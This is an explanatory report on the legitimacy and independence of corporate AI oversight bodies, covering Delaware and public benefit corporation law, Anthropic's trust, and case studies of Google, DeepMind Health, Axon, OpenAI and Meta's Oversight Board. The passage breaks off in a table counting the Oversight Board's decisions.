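# Legitimacy and Independence of Corporate AI Oversight Boards

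## What corporate AI oversight boards are, and what legitimacy and independence mean

A corporate AI oversight board is a standing body, inside or outside an AI company, whose job is to check management's decisions. Companies call these bodies committees, councils, trusts or panels, but the names don't reliably indicate what they can do. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Axon, a maker of Tasers and other police equipment, have each set up at least one.

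AI oversight boards are meant to address a conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing an AI system, and it usually also judges whether the system is safe enough to release. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (April 2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out that commercial pressure might lead a company to cut corners on safety. They give the example of Google, which announced after OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Markets correct only part of this problem. Anthropic, explaining its own governance, argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company.

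An AI company that wants outsiders to trust it can offer to submit to an oversight body. But the company itself creates that body, writes its rules, picks its first members and usually funds it. Most disputes about these bodies stem from the company's role in creating them.

### Who controls a corporation by default

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any of them, with or without a reason. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Users, employees and people whom an AI system harms have no role in this arrangement unless they own shares. According to Anthropic, only shareholders have the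 right to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares, which gives them the same financial interest as shareholders.

A company can depart from the default in ways that affect oversight. The board can delegate its powers to a committee, which may then act with the board's full authority on most matters but cannot change the bylaws. Only directors can sit on such a committee, so outside experts can only advise it. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The certificate can also assign some of the board's powers to people who are not directors. On its face, this rule would let a company give an outside panel a veto over releases, though Schuett and colleagues caution that the law may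 limit how much power a company can transfer.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware created for profit-making companies with a declared public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

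Public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters most when money and purpose conflict openly. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the forum against the price.

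The duty is only weakly enforced. Under the statute, directors "shall" balance competing interests, but they owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the public benefit. A decision passes if it is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold is far easier to meet in a company as large as Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), so at that valuation shareholders with roughly one part in 750,000 of the company can now sue.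 Members of the public still cannot, and shareholders who sue still face a lenient test in court.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board of directors chooses the objectives and the standards of measurement. Publishing the report and seeking outside certification are optional unless the company's own rules require them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) exceeds the minimum because the company publishes it and plans to issue one every year, but it is still a self-assessment against Anthropic's own definition of success, with closing commentary from the company's own trust. The experts Ortutay interviewed similarly complained that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

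Anthropic created a trust because it did not consider PBC status enough. It wrote that PBC status legally permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who would insist on it. That seems a fair reading of the statute, and it explains why companies with a public purpose in their charters also create oversight bodies.

### Four kinds of oversight body

The most useful way to sort these bodies is by the strongest thing each can do when it disagrees with management.

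| Strongest power | What follows when the body objects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To advise | The company may ignore the objection and put up with the publicity | Google's short-lived external advisory council; Axon's AI ethics board |
| To issue binding decisions | The company has bound itself to comply, on the subjects it agreed to submit | Meta's Oversight Board, on posts on Facebook and Instagram |
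| To halt a release or dismiss management | The release stops, or the chief executive goes | The OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| To elect directors | Nothing at once, but the body can replace directors who disregard it | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The table is not a ranking, because a binding decision about one deleted photograph may matter less than good advice about an entire product line that the company happens to take. The power to elect directors reaches furthest, because directors control everything else, but it is slow and indirect. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers; if the trustees disagree with them, they have to go through the effort of removing directors. A committee that can halt a release is faster, but its members are directors, so their power lasts only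 as long as whoever appoints directors leaves them in place.

### The design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies considering such a body, and grouped the decisions under five questions: what the body is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. They define an "ethics board" as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so the questions apply to all four kinds in the table.

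They list six responsibilities a body could have: advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and the publication of research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. The demands on members vary a good deal. Interpreting a principle such as "be socially beneficial" takes judgment and some hours of reading, while reviewing a company's risk management takes specialised knowledge that most members will lack and more time than a part-time body has.

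Legal form involves the hardest trade-off, because more independent bodies tend to have less information. An external body is a separate legal entity that can bind the company through a contract, and its members depend less on the company's internal incentives. An internal body consists of employees, who know the firm and hear things early, but management can disband it at any time and nobody can enforce its decisions. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to choose a strong external body because it would take power away from them. They add that a company could still defy a binding decision, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

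This division into external bodies and bodies of employees omits committees of directors, which under Delaware law can use the board's own powers. No contractor or employee team has those powers. The paper raises the idea of letting an ethics board appoint directors only as a question for further research. Anthropic announced a trust with the power to appoint directors the same year.

Many of the remaining choices look like formalities but affect the body's independence or its ability to act. The paper argues that filling its own vacancies would make the body more independent, and that the company should never be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. If the quorum (the number of members who must be present for a vote) is too high, the body is less likely to act, and if it can meet only when the company asks, it cannot respond to an emergency. A company that wants to keep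 some control might let its directors override a decision, provided they reach the same voting majority as the body did. Direct funding gives the company leverage, but paying several years in advance through a trust reduces it. The company can also withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, so members need more than one source.

The paper offers a set of design options drawn from a handful of cases, but it does not measure which designs reduced risk. It concludes that most of a body's value depends on its members and on "their willingness and ability" to pursue its mission.

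### Legitimacy

A body has legitimacy when the people its decisions affect accept its right to decide. Whether it decides well is a separate question, since people obey courts whose rulings they think mistaken and may reject a sensible ruling from a body they think has no right to make one. *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) describes the function of legitimacy as ensuring voluntary compliance with decisions that people do not welcome. A body needs more legitimacy when the stakes are higher. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that policies that interfere with life, liberty or property need stronger justification than policies that leave everyone better off. By that standard, a board that decides whether to release a model able to help with biological weapons needs far more legitimacy than a board that rules on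 labels for edited photographs.

Why would anyone accept such a body? Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of research on organisations, distinguished three grounds:

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A bank that buys an AI model may welcome the developer's safety board because the board's reviews make an expensive failure less likely.
- Moral legitimacy rests on the judgment that the body is right and proper. A civil liberties group might support a board that hears people whom a face-recognition system has misidentified, simply because they deserve a hearing, even though the group gains nothing.
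- Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity. Reinecke and Bommel describe it as a matter of taken-for-granted assumptions that people use to place an organisation in a known category. Meta's Oversight Board takes cases and publishes rulings, and commentators nicknamed it Facebook's supreme court; a reader who thinks of it as a court may grant it some of the authority of courts without asking who set it up.

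Scharpf's own distinction concerns government and is more demanding. Input legitimacy comes from arrangements that make decisions respond to what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from arrangements that people trust to solve their common problems effectively. An AI company would be relying on input legitimacy if its users elected its oversight board, and on output legitimacy if it appointed unelected security specialists on the argument that they would catch dangerous flaws before release. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the accountability, transparency and openness of the process between input and output. A board that takes public comments and publishes its reasons, including dissents, has a claim to throughput legitimacy.

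Nearly all corporate AI bodies rely on output legitimacy, partly because input legitimacy is difficult to arrange. Scharpf notes that not every collection of people forms a political community in which a majority can legitimately bind the rest, and a chatbot's users in 150 countries are a weak candidate for one. These bodies are usually compared to independent central banks, whose governors are also unelected, but central banks are ultimately subject to an electorate. A central bank's independence rests on legislation that fixes its purposes and means, and elected politicians can reverse its choices or revoke its independence if it stays in conflict with the majority for long enough. Ultimate authority over a corporate oversight board lies with the company's shareholders and directors, whose conduct the board is supposed to check.

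A company can also gain legitimacy without giving anything up. Schuett and colleagues observe that celebrity members add "glamor" that a company could use for public relations. Co-optation means bringing outsiders into a structure to make the company more accepted, without giving them control. The opposite is devolution of authority, in which the company transfers a defined power that it cannot take back alone.

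### Credible commitment

The economic idea of credible commitment separates the two. A promise is credible only if breaking it is impossible or would leave whoever made it worse off than keeping it.

Suppose a company promises to delay any model that its outside panel calls unsafe, and signs a contract to pay $50 million if it breaks the promise. If a delay would cost the company $10 million, it keeps its word. If a delay would cost $500 million, it can release the model, pay the penalty and come out $450 million ahead. The penalty therefore fails in the high-stakes case that outsiders were worried about. A realistic calculation would also include lawsuits, bad press and resignations, which can be substantial in a field where skilled staff are scarce. The problem remains, though, because the reward for breaking a promise tends to be largest when the promise matters most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell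 University told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, but the words had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them.

A company can strengthen a promise by raising the penalty for breaking it. A more robust method is to give the power to someone else, under rules that require that person's consent before the company can take it back. The size of the temptation then matters less, because management cannot reclaim the power alone. The remaining weakness is the procedure for amending the rules. Anthropic acknowledged this when it described its trust. It wanted an arrangement that would be hard to undo, but it also thought that a company rarely gets something like this right on the first try. It therefore included "failsafe" provisions, which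 let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows. The strength of such a commitment depends on the exact percentage and on who holds the votes.

A company may in good faith want a way to undo its oversight arrangement, because a board that nobody can remove may turn out to be foolish or captured by a faction. Schuett and colleagues accept that an ethics board with substantial powers would itself need oversight. Both options have drawbacks, and a company that claims to have avoided them all has probably not described its amendment rules in full.

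### Independence, competence and representativeness

Formal independence comes from a board's rules on how members join and leave, how long they serve, who pays them, and which powers they hold. Actual independence is the ability and willingness to decide against the company in practice. Members can be willing to oppose the company even when the rules give them almost no power. Axon's ethics board could only advise, yet nine of its eleven members publicly resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

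Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ortutay reports that the trust can fill or vacate one of those seats only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

Independence also differs from competence, the ability to judge the matter in hand, and from representativeness, the degree to which members come from, or answer to, the people affected. For example, a company whose AI system decides which emergency patients a hospital's doctors see first might appoint five retired judges to oversee the system, giving them single ten-year terms, paying them from an endowment and giving up any right to remove them. The judges would have excellent formal independence even if none of them could read a statistical evaluation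 and no patient or nurse had a say in choosing them. Replacing them with the company's best engineers would increase competence but reduce independence. Members elected by patients would be representative but might still be unable to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

Real bodies show the same unevenness. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined its trust, it stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. It also said that they are chosen for expertise, which is a claim to competence, but it did not claim that they represent anyone, and the trustees elect their own successors. Their competence is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". How serious that objection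 is depends on the task. A former central banker has ample institutional experience, which is needed to choose sound directors, but judging whether those directors were right to release a particular model takes technical knowledge, and trustees without it would have to rely on management's account.

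## Advisory boards that could only recommend

An advisory board is the easiest oversight body to set up because the company gives up no control. Management chooses the members, decides which products and policies to show them, hears their recommendations and then does what it thinks best. Schuett and colleagues argue that such a board can do more if it has a direct channel to the board of directors. They concede that it usually can't force the directors to act, and that it will struggle if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige.

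When management ignores their advice, board members can only make that advice public, if their terms allow it, or resign. Both sanctions work by damaging the company's reputation, so they have little force unless customers, staff, investors or legislators are paying attention.

### Google's external advisory council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, the company's work on drones for the US Department of Defense. Google decided not to pursue the relationship and wrote a set of AI principles, according to IT Pro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. On 26 March 2019 it added the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced that the council's eight members would discuss hard questions under the principles, such as facial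 recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would serve for 2019 and meet four times, starting in April.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", so members would have had some say over the questions. The company planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. In the announcement, it did not commit to answering recommendations or explaining why it rejected any.

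The membership was broad and included Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai; the mathematician Bubacarr Bah; the philosopher Luciano Floridi; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a start-up in the energy and defence industries; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

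The council collapsed over James's appointment. By 1 April almost a thousand Google staff, academics and other technology figures had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). More than two thousand Google staff eventually signed a petition to remove her over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change, 9to5Google reported. Acquisti resigned. Bryson defended her decision to stay and said on Twitter that she knew worse things about another member. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, writing at the top of Walker's post that it "can't function as we wanted".

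The dispute was over who belonged on the council, which had not yet given Google any advice to overrule. Google alone had picked the members, and its announcement gave no procedure for objecting to one, so opponents could only press the company to back down. A public nomination process might not have satisfied them, but the argument would at least have happened before the launch. Google kept its AI principles and promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

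### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

A DeepMind panel in London had far more freedom. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals and announced nine independent reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to patients with acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust had transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind in late 2015 to test the app.

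The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the members personally, and none had worked with him before. They signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. They elected their own chair and set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish a report every year. The members were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts without needing its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company agreed to raise the budget somewhat.

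The panel used the money to hire experts to assess matters its members could not have judged alone. A security firm tested the app and the data centre and found eleven vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. Ergonomics consultants noticed that clinicians could not use the screens while wearing surgical gloves. A lawyer with access to the unredacted contracts concluded that DeepMind had processed the patient data only on the hospital's behalf and had not broken its agreements.

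That legal opinion left open whether the hospital had broken the law, and the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled the day before the panel's report came out that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced the original data-sharing agreement in November 2016, after *New Scientist* and other outlets criticised it. A journalist and a regulator therefore dealt with the most serious problem in DeepMind Health's history, and the panel mostly confirmed their work.

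The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's recommendations did have effects. DeepMind published its later contracts with hospitals, as the panel had asked, and dealt with the security findings. In its second report (2018), the panel wrote that public engagement, which it had criticised a year earlier, had changed more than any other part of the company's work. The panel also drew up twelve principles, on matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and avoiding monopoly, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them.

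The second report also asked whether Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google, could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. This turned out to matter more than anything else the panel raised. The law would still bind the unit, but many of its commitments went further than the law required, and the reviewers asked, "could this all be ended?" They recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied for the company that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

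New terms in the same report, all of which the panel accepted, slightly reduced its independence. Each member would receive £6,157 a year, which the reviewers had sought because only people with generous employers could afford to serve unpaid. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Reviewers would also give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The notice period is short and a reasonable way to catch errors. The company's final say over appointments is harder to defend, since the panel was called independent.

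On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the health unit to Google to expand Streams. Phil Booth of medConfidential, a health privacy group, complained in IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* that the unit's staff had promised to keep the data away from Google, and that DeepMind's owners had then given Google the whole team, "data included". The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. Google first talked about restructuring the panel and then abolished it, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

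The panel may also have been less content than its reports suggested. Techzine, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, described disputes over the reviewers' access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. In 2017 the panel had praised its "almost unfettered access", which *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) described as full access. Access may have worsened after 2017, or the members may have been less critical in print than in meetings. Either way, a panel's published satisfaction with its access is weak evidence that the access was good.

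The board left behind two detailed reports, the expert reviews attached to them, and contracts that the public would probably not otherwise have seen. No one remained to check whether Google kept DeepMind's voluntary promises.

### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon's board had the strongest record of changing what a company sold. It could examine products before release, vote on them and publish reports. Axon had committed to consult the board but not to follow its recommendations. In 2019 the company took the board's advice to keep facial recognition out of its products.

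The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists further results. Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media websites and had supported legislation to control licence plate readers. It had also created a coalition of community leaders after the board insisted that communities, rather than the police, were Axon's ultimate customers. Advisers have an interest in exaggerating their influence, but these nine were leaving in anger and had no reason to flatter Axon. They also acknowledged that the company had rejected some of their earlier advice.

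In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser, for use only where it might spare a police officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Because it knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls a responsible trial would need. It also began work on a public report.

Then, on 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming in real time. The board had warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance and had never reviewed this plan. Before the announcement, members pleaded with Axon to pull back.

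Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended the announcement in an interview with the Associated Press. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he believed the drone could save lives and should be part of the public conversation about school safety. Barry Friedman, a board member, pointed out that even on its own best timeline, Axon would have nothing to deploy for a couple of years. Fronteras Desk's article of the same title quotes him as asking, "Why was it necessary to jump ahead like this?"

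Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. Accounts differ on how many members remained. Schuett and colleagues give the board eleven members before the resignations, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives it thirteen. The board must have had at least twelve when it voted 8–4. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

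Later that year Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company later bought a maker of military drones. The resignations stopped one project, at least for a time, but Axon continued to pursue drones.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

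In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight specialists in psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the members advise and pose questions, but that OpenAI remains "responsible for the decisions we make." The company promised to hold regular meetings and share the outcomes, but it did not promise a report written by the council.

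OpenAI says it consulted several of the council's members about parental controls before the council formally existed, and that their comments affected which controls it built first and the tone of the message parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds that the company worked with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

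The council's advice has also conflicted with a product plan. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X, without warning his own staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

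OpenAI's age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have accessed the erotic chats.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying that it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It still expected to release the feature eventually. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Android Authority reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still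 had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council's advice seems not to have been enough by itself. Its unanimous vote in January did not change the plan, and the company retreated only once the age checks had proved unreliable and investors and employees were also objecting. The council probably helped, because newspapers repeated its specific and memorable warning while the decision was still open. But the public learned of the vote from reporters, and OpenAI could revive the feature without asking the council again.

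The membership has also changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford among the original eight members. A later version of OpenAI's announcement names only the other six and gives no reason. No public evidence links their absence to adult mode, but OpenAI should explain it if it wants outsiders to trust the council.

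### Why the bodies failed, and what resignation achieved

Of the ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon, only Axon's collapsed because the company ignored it, although critics often cite all three together as proof that companies ignore such boards. Google's council lacked an accepted way of choosing members, and DeepMind's panel belonged to a unit whose owner could eliminate the panel by reorganising the unit.

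These failures call for different remedies. The power to issue binding decisions, which Meta's Oversight Board has, would have helped at Axon, where the members knew what they wanted to stop. At Google, it would probably have made the fight over James worse, because more would have depended on who sat on the board. DeepMind's reviewers could have lost even a veto over every product when the unit changed hands, unless the veto also bound the new owner.

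Resignations mattered more at Axon than at Google. Only Acquisti resigned from Google's council, while Bryson stayed, and most of the pressure came from two thousand employees. At Axon, nine board members resigned together with a joint statement, and the company halted the project at once. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director for surveillance had sat on the board, credited both the members and everyone who had protested on social media.

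The resignations at Axon suggest that advisers will tolerate being overruled for years if the company consults them first. Eight members had voted against the trial but nine resigned, so at least one of those who left had not voted against it. The members wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had accepted earlier rejections. They would not accept Axon skipping the consultation and then announcing a version of the idea that went far beyond the one they had already advised against.

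Several conditions favoured the nine who resigned. They were well-known experts whose names Axon had used to reassure the public, they left within days of the announcement, and the drones were already getting heavy news coverage. Axon also had little to lose by stopping, since the product was years from sale. A board that resigned over a finished product with paying customers would be asking the company to give up much more. It might still embarrass the company, but it would be less likely to stop the release.

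The public also loses when board members resign. The departing members said the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of building, which they could use to inform legislators and activists, and they lost that view when they left. The sharpest critics tend to leave first, the members most comfortable with management stay, and the company fills the vacancies or designs a narrower body, as Axon did. Threatening to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, but only if management believes the threat.

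### The case for advisory boards

Defenders of advisory boards can point to their speed and expertise, the candour they allow, and the advice that companies have adopted. The records support some of these claims better than others.

A company can recruit advisers in weeks, without amending its charter or negotiating with shareholders, and OpenAI was consulting experts informally months before it had a council. But this speed has drawbacks. DeepMind's reviewers wrote that their panel had been "established at speed" and had to invent its rules as it went, including how to choose future members. Google's haste was worse, because it announced its board's members before finding out whether its employees would accept them.

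Both boards showed strong expertise. DeepMind's reviewers obtained a legal opinion, security tests and clinical assessments for less than £60,000, and they published even the unflattering findings. OpenAI's council identified the dangers of adult mode, and the company later gave similar reasons for shelving it.

One argument for advisory boards is that managers will show unfinished plans to people who can't block them. Suleyman wrote that DeepMind needed critics "to yell at us", and he seems to have meant it, since he waived the usual secrecy agreements despite his lawyers' reluctance. Axon's members also saw products long before the public did. But this candour failed when a chief executive was personally attached to an idea. Smith announced the school drones without consulting the board, and Altman had promised erotica to the public three months before the council was briefed. This put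 advisers at both companies in a very weak position, because they had to argue against a commitment the chief executive had already made in public.

Much of the advice that companies adopted was easy to follow. A large company can publish a contract, fix a security flaw or soften the wording of a message to parents at little expense, and doing so may improve the product. Axon's decision on facial recognition is the best counterexample, because the company gave up a capability that some police forces would presumably have bought. DeepMind did not act in time on the one recommendation that would have limited its owner's freedom.

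These cases probably make advisory boards look worse than they are, because reporters are more likely to cover a collapse than a quiet success. Schuett and colleagues mention that Microsoft has an internal committee that advises its leadership on AI, and that an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Outsiders have few ways to check how much such committees change. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a company's other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it, which is dangerous when the board has only enough time and knowledge for a quick check.

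## Binding decisions by an outside body: Meta's Oversight Board

None of the boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon or OpenAI could make the company do anything. But in 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, promised to obey an outside panel, the Oversight Board, on whether particular posts stay on its platforms. The board has since issued more than 200 rulings, and its members say Meta has carried out every one. In 2026 several members urged AI companies to set up similar bodies.

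Facebook was in serious trouble when it made the promise. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the board, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that the board began in "utter crisis" (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and critics blamed the company's carelessness for violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside the company, said Mark Zuckerberg had very little to lose. Several other platforms, including TikTok, told her they had considered similar boards and decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

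### The charter and the trust

Zuckerberg had called for a "supreme court" to settle difficult questions about content. The charter Facebook published in September 2019 let the board overrule even him on such questions, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

The charter divides control among Meta, the board and a trust that separates them. Meta initially put $130 million into the trust. Trustees hold the money and supervise a separate company that employs the board's staff and pays its members, so no Meta manager decides what a member earns. By spring 2026, the board had received more than $280 million from Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

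The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but it can decline to pay more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Carozza announced on behalf of the board that Meta had committed money through 2028. A person familiar with the board later told Engadget that Meta had paid only half of a smaller instalment for 2028 while the two sides discussed the board's future. Meta replied that "nothing has changed." In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the board called its dependence on a single contributor a vulnerability but said that it had not compromised the board's independence.

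Meta can't amend the charter unless majorities of both the board and the trustees agree. On paper, Meta has transferred authority over a small area, because management alone can't cancel the board's power over posts. The same rule stops the board from expanding its work without Meta's agreement. In the autumn of 2025 the board began talks about also advising AI companies, and by the following spring Meta had not agreed. Meta had readily accepted an earlier change that allowed the trust to fund a body to mediate moderation disputes in Europe, but AI companies are its competitors, and board members have spent years hearing confidential details of how Meta works.

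### Choosing the members

Facebook chose four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other initial members. The first twenty members were announced in May 2020. The board now selects new members, and the trustees appoint them to three-year terms that can be renewed twice. The trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings.

Meta's early choice of members still matters because those members went on to choose their colleagues. The founding member who wrote for Just Security acknowledges that representation is still uneven and wants fewer lawyers and more members from outside North America and Europe, including ordinary users and the workers who label data for AI systems.

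Yoshino recalls about a dozen rounds of interviews. He kept asking whether the board's decisions would bind Meta, because he didn't want to become a "heat shield" for the company. Someone with his reputation didn't need to take the job, which is probably a better safeguard than most of the written rules.

### From an appeal to a ruling

A user must appeal to Meta before going to the board. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members picks a few cases that raise questions affecting many other posts. A panel of five, with at least one member from the region concerned, then reads submissions from the user, Meta, experts and the public. The panel drafts a decision, and a majority of the full board must approve it before publication. The bylaws allow 90 days for an ordinary case and provide a faster procedure for urgent ones.

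Yoshino compares the panel's reasoning to a court's review of legislation. The panel first asks whether Meta applied its own published rule correctly, then whether the rule respects international human rights law. A rule can fail the second test if, for example, users had no fair notice of it or it restricts speech out of proportion to the harm.

In one case, a user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. The board read it as a message that transgender people should kill themselves and found that it broke Meta's rules on self-injury and hate speech. Meta was bound by that finding, but it only had to answer the board's question about whether it trained its moderators to recognise coded attacks of this kind.

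When the board decides that a post should be removed or restored, Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It should also treat identical posts in a similar context the same way where feasible. Meta has 60 days to reply publicly to a recommendation, which it may reject. It can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on a broad question, and the opinion consists entirely of recommendations.

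The difference between the board's binding decisions and its recommendations mattered in 2023, when the board considered a video of a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with beatings. Meta had left the video up, for reasons Yoshino concedes were arguable. The board ordered Meta to remove it, and its members worried that Hun Sen might expel Facebook from Cambodia or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

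### Counting what the board has achieved

The board and Meta each provide counts of the board's work, but these measure different things. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) gives the board's totals, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's.

| What they counted | Figure | As of | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | More than 200 | July 2026 | Yoshino and Lemos |
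| Recommendations issued | More than 300 | July 2026 | Yoshino and Lemos |
| Recommendations that Meta has answered | 326 | 31 December 2025 | Turner |
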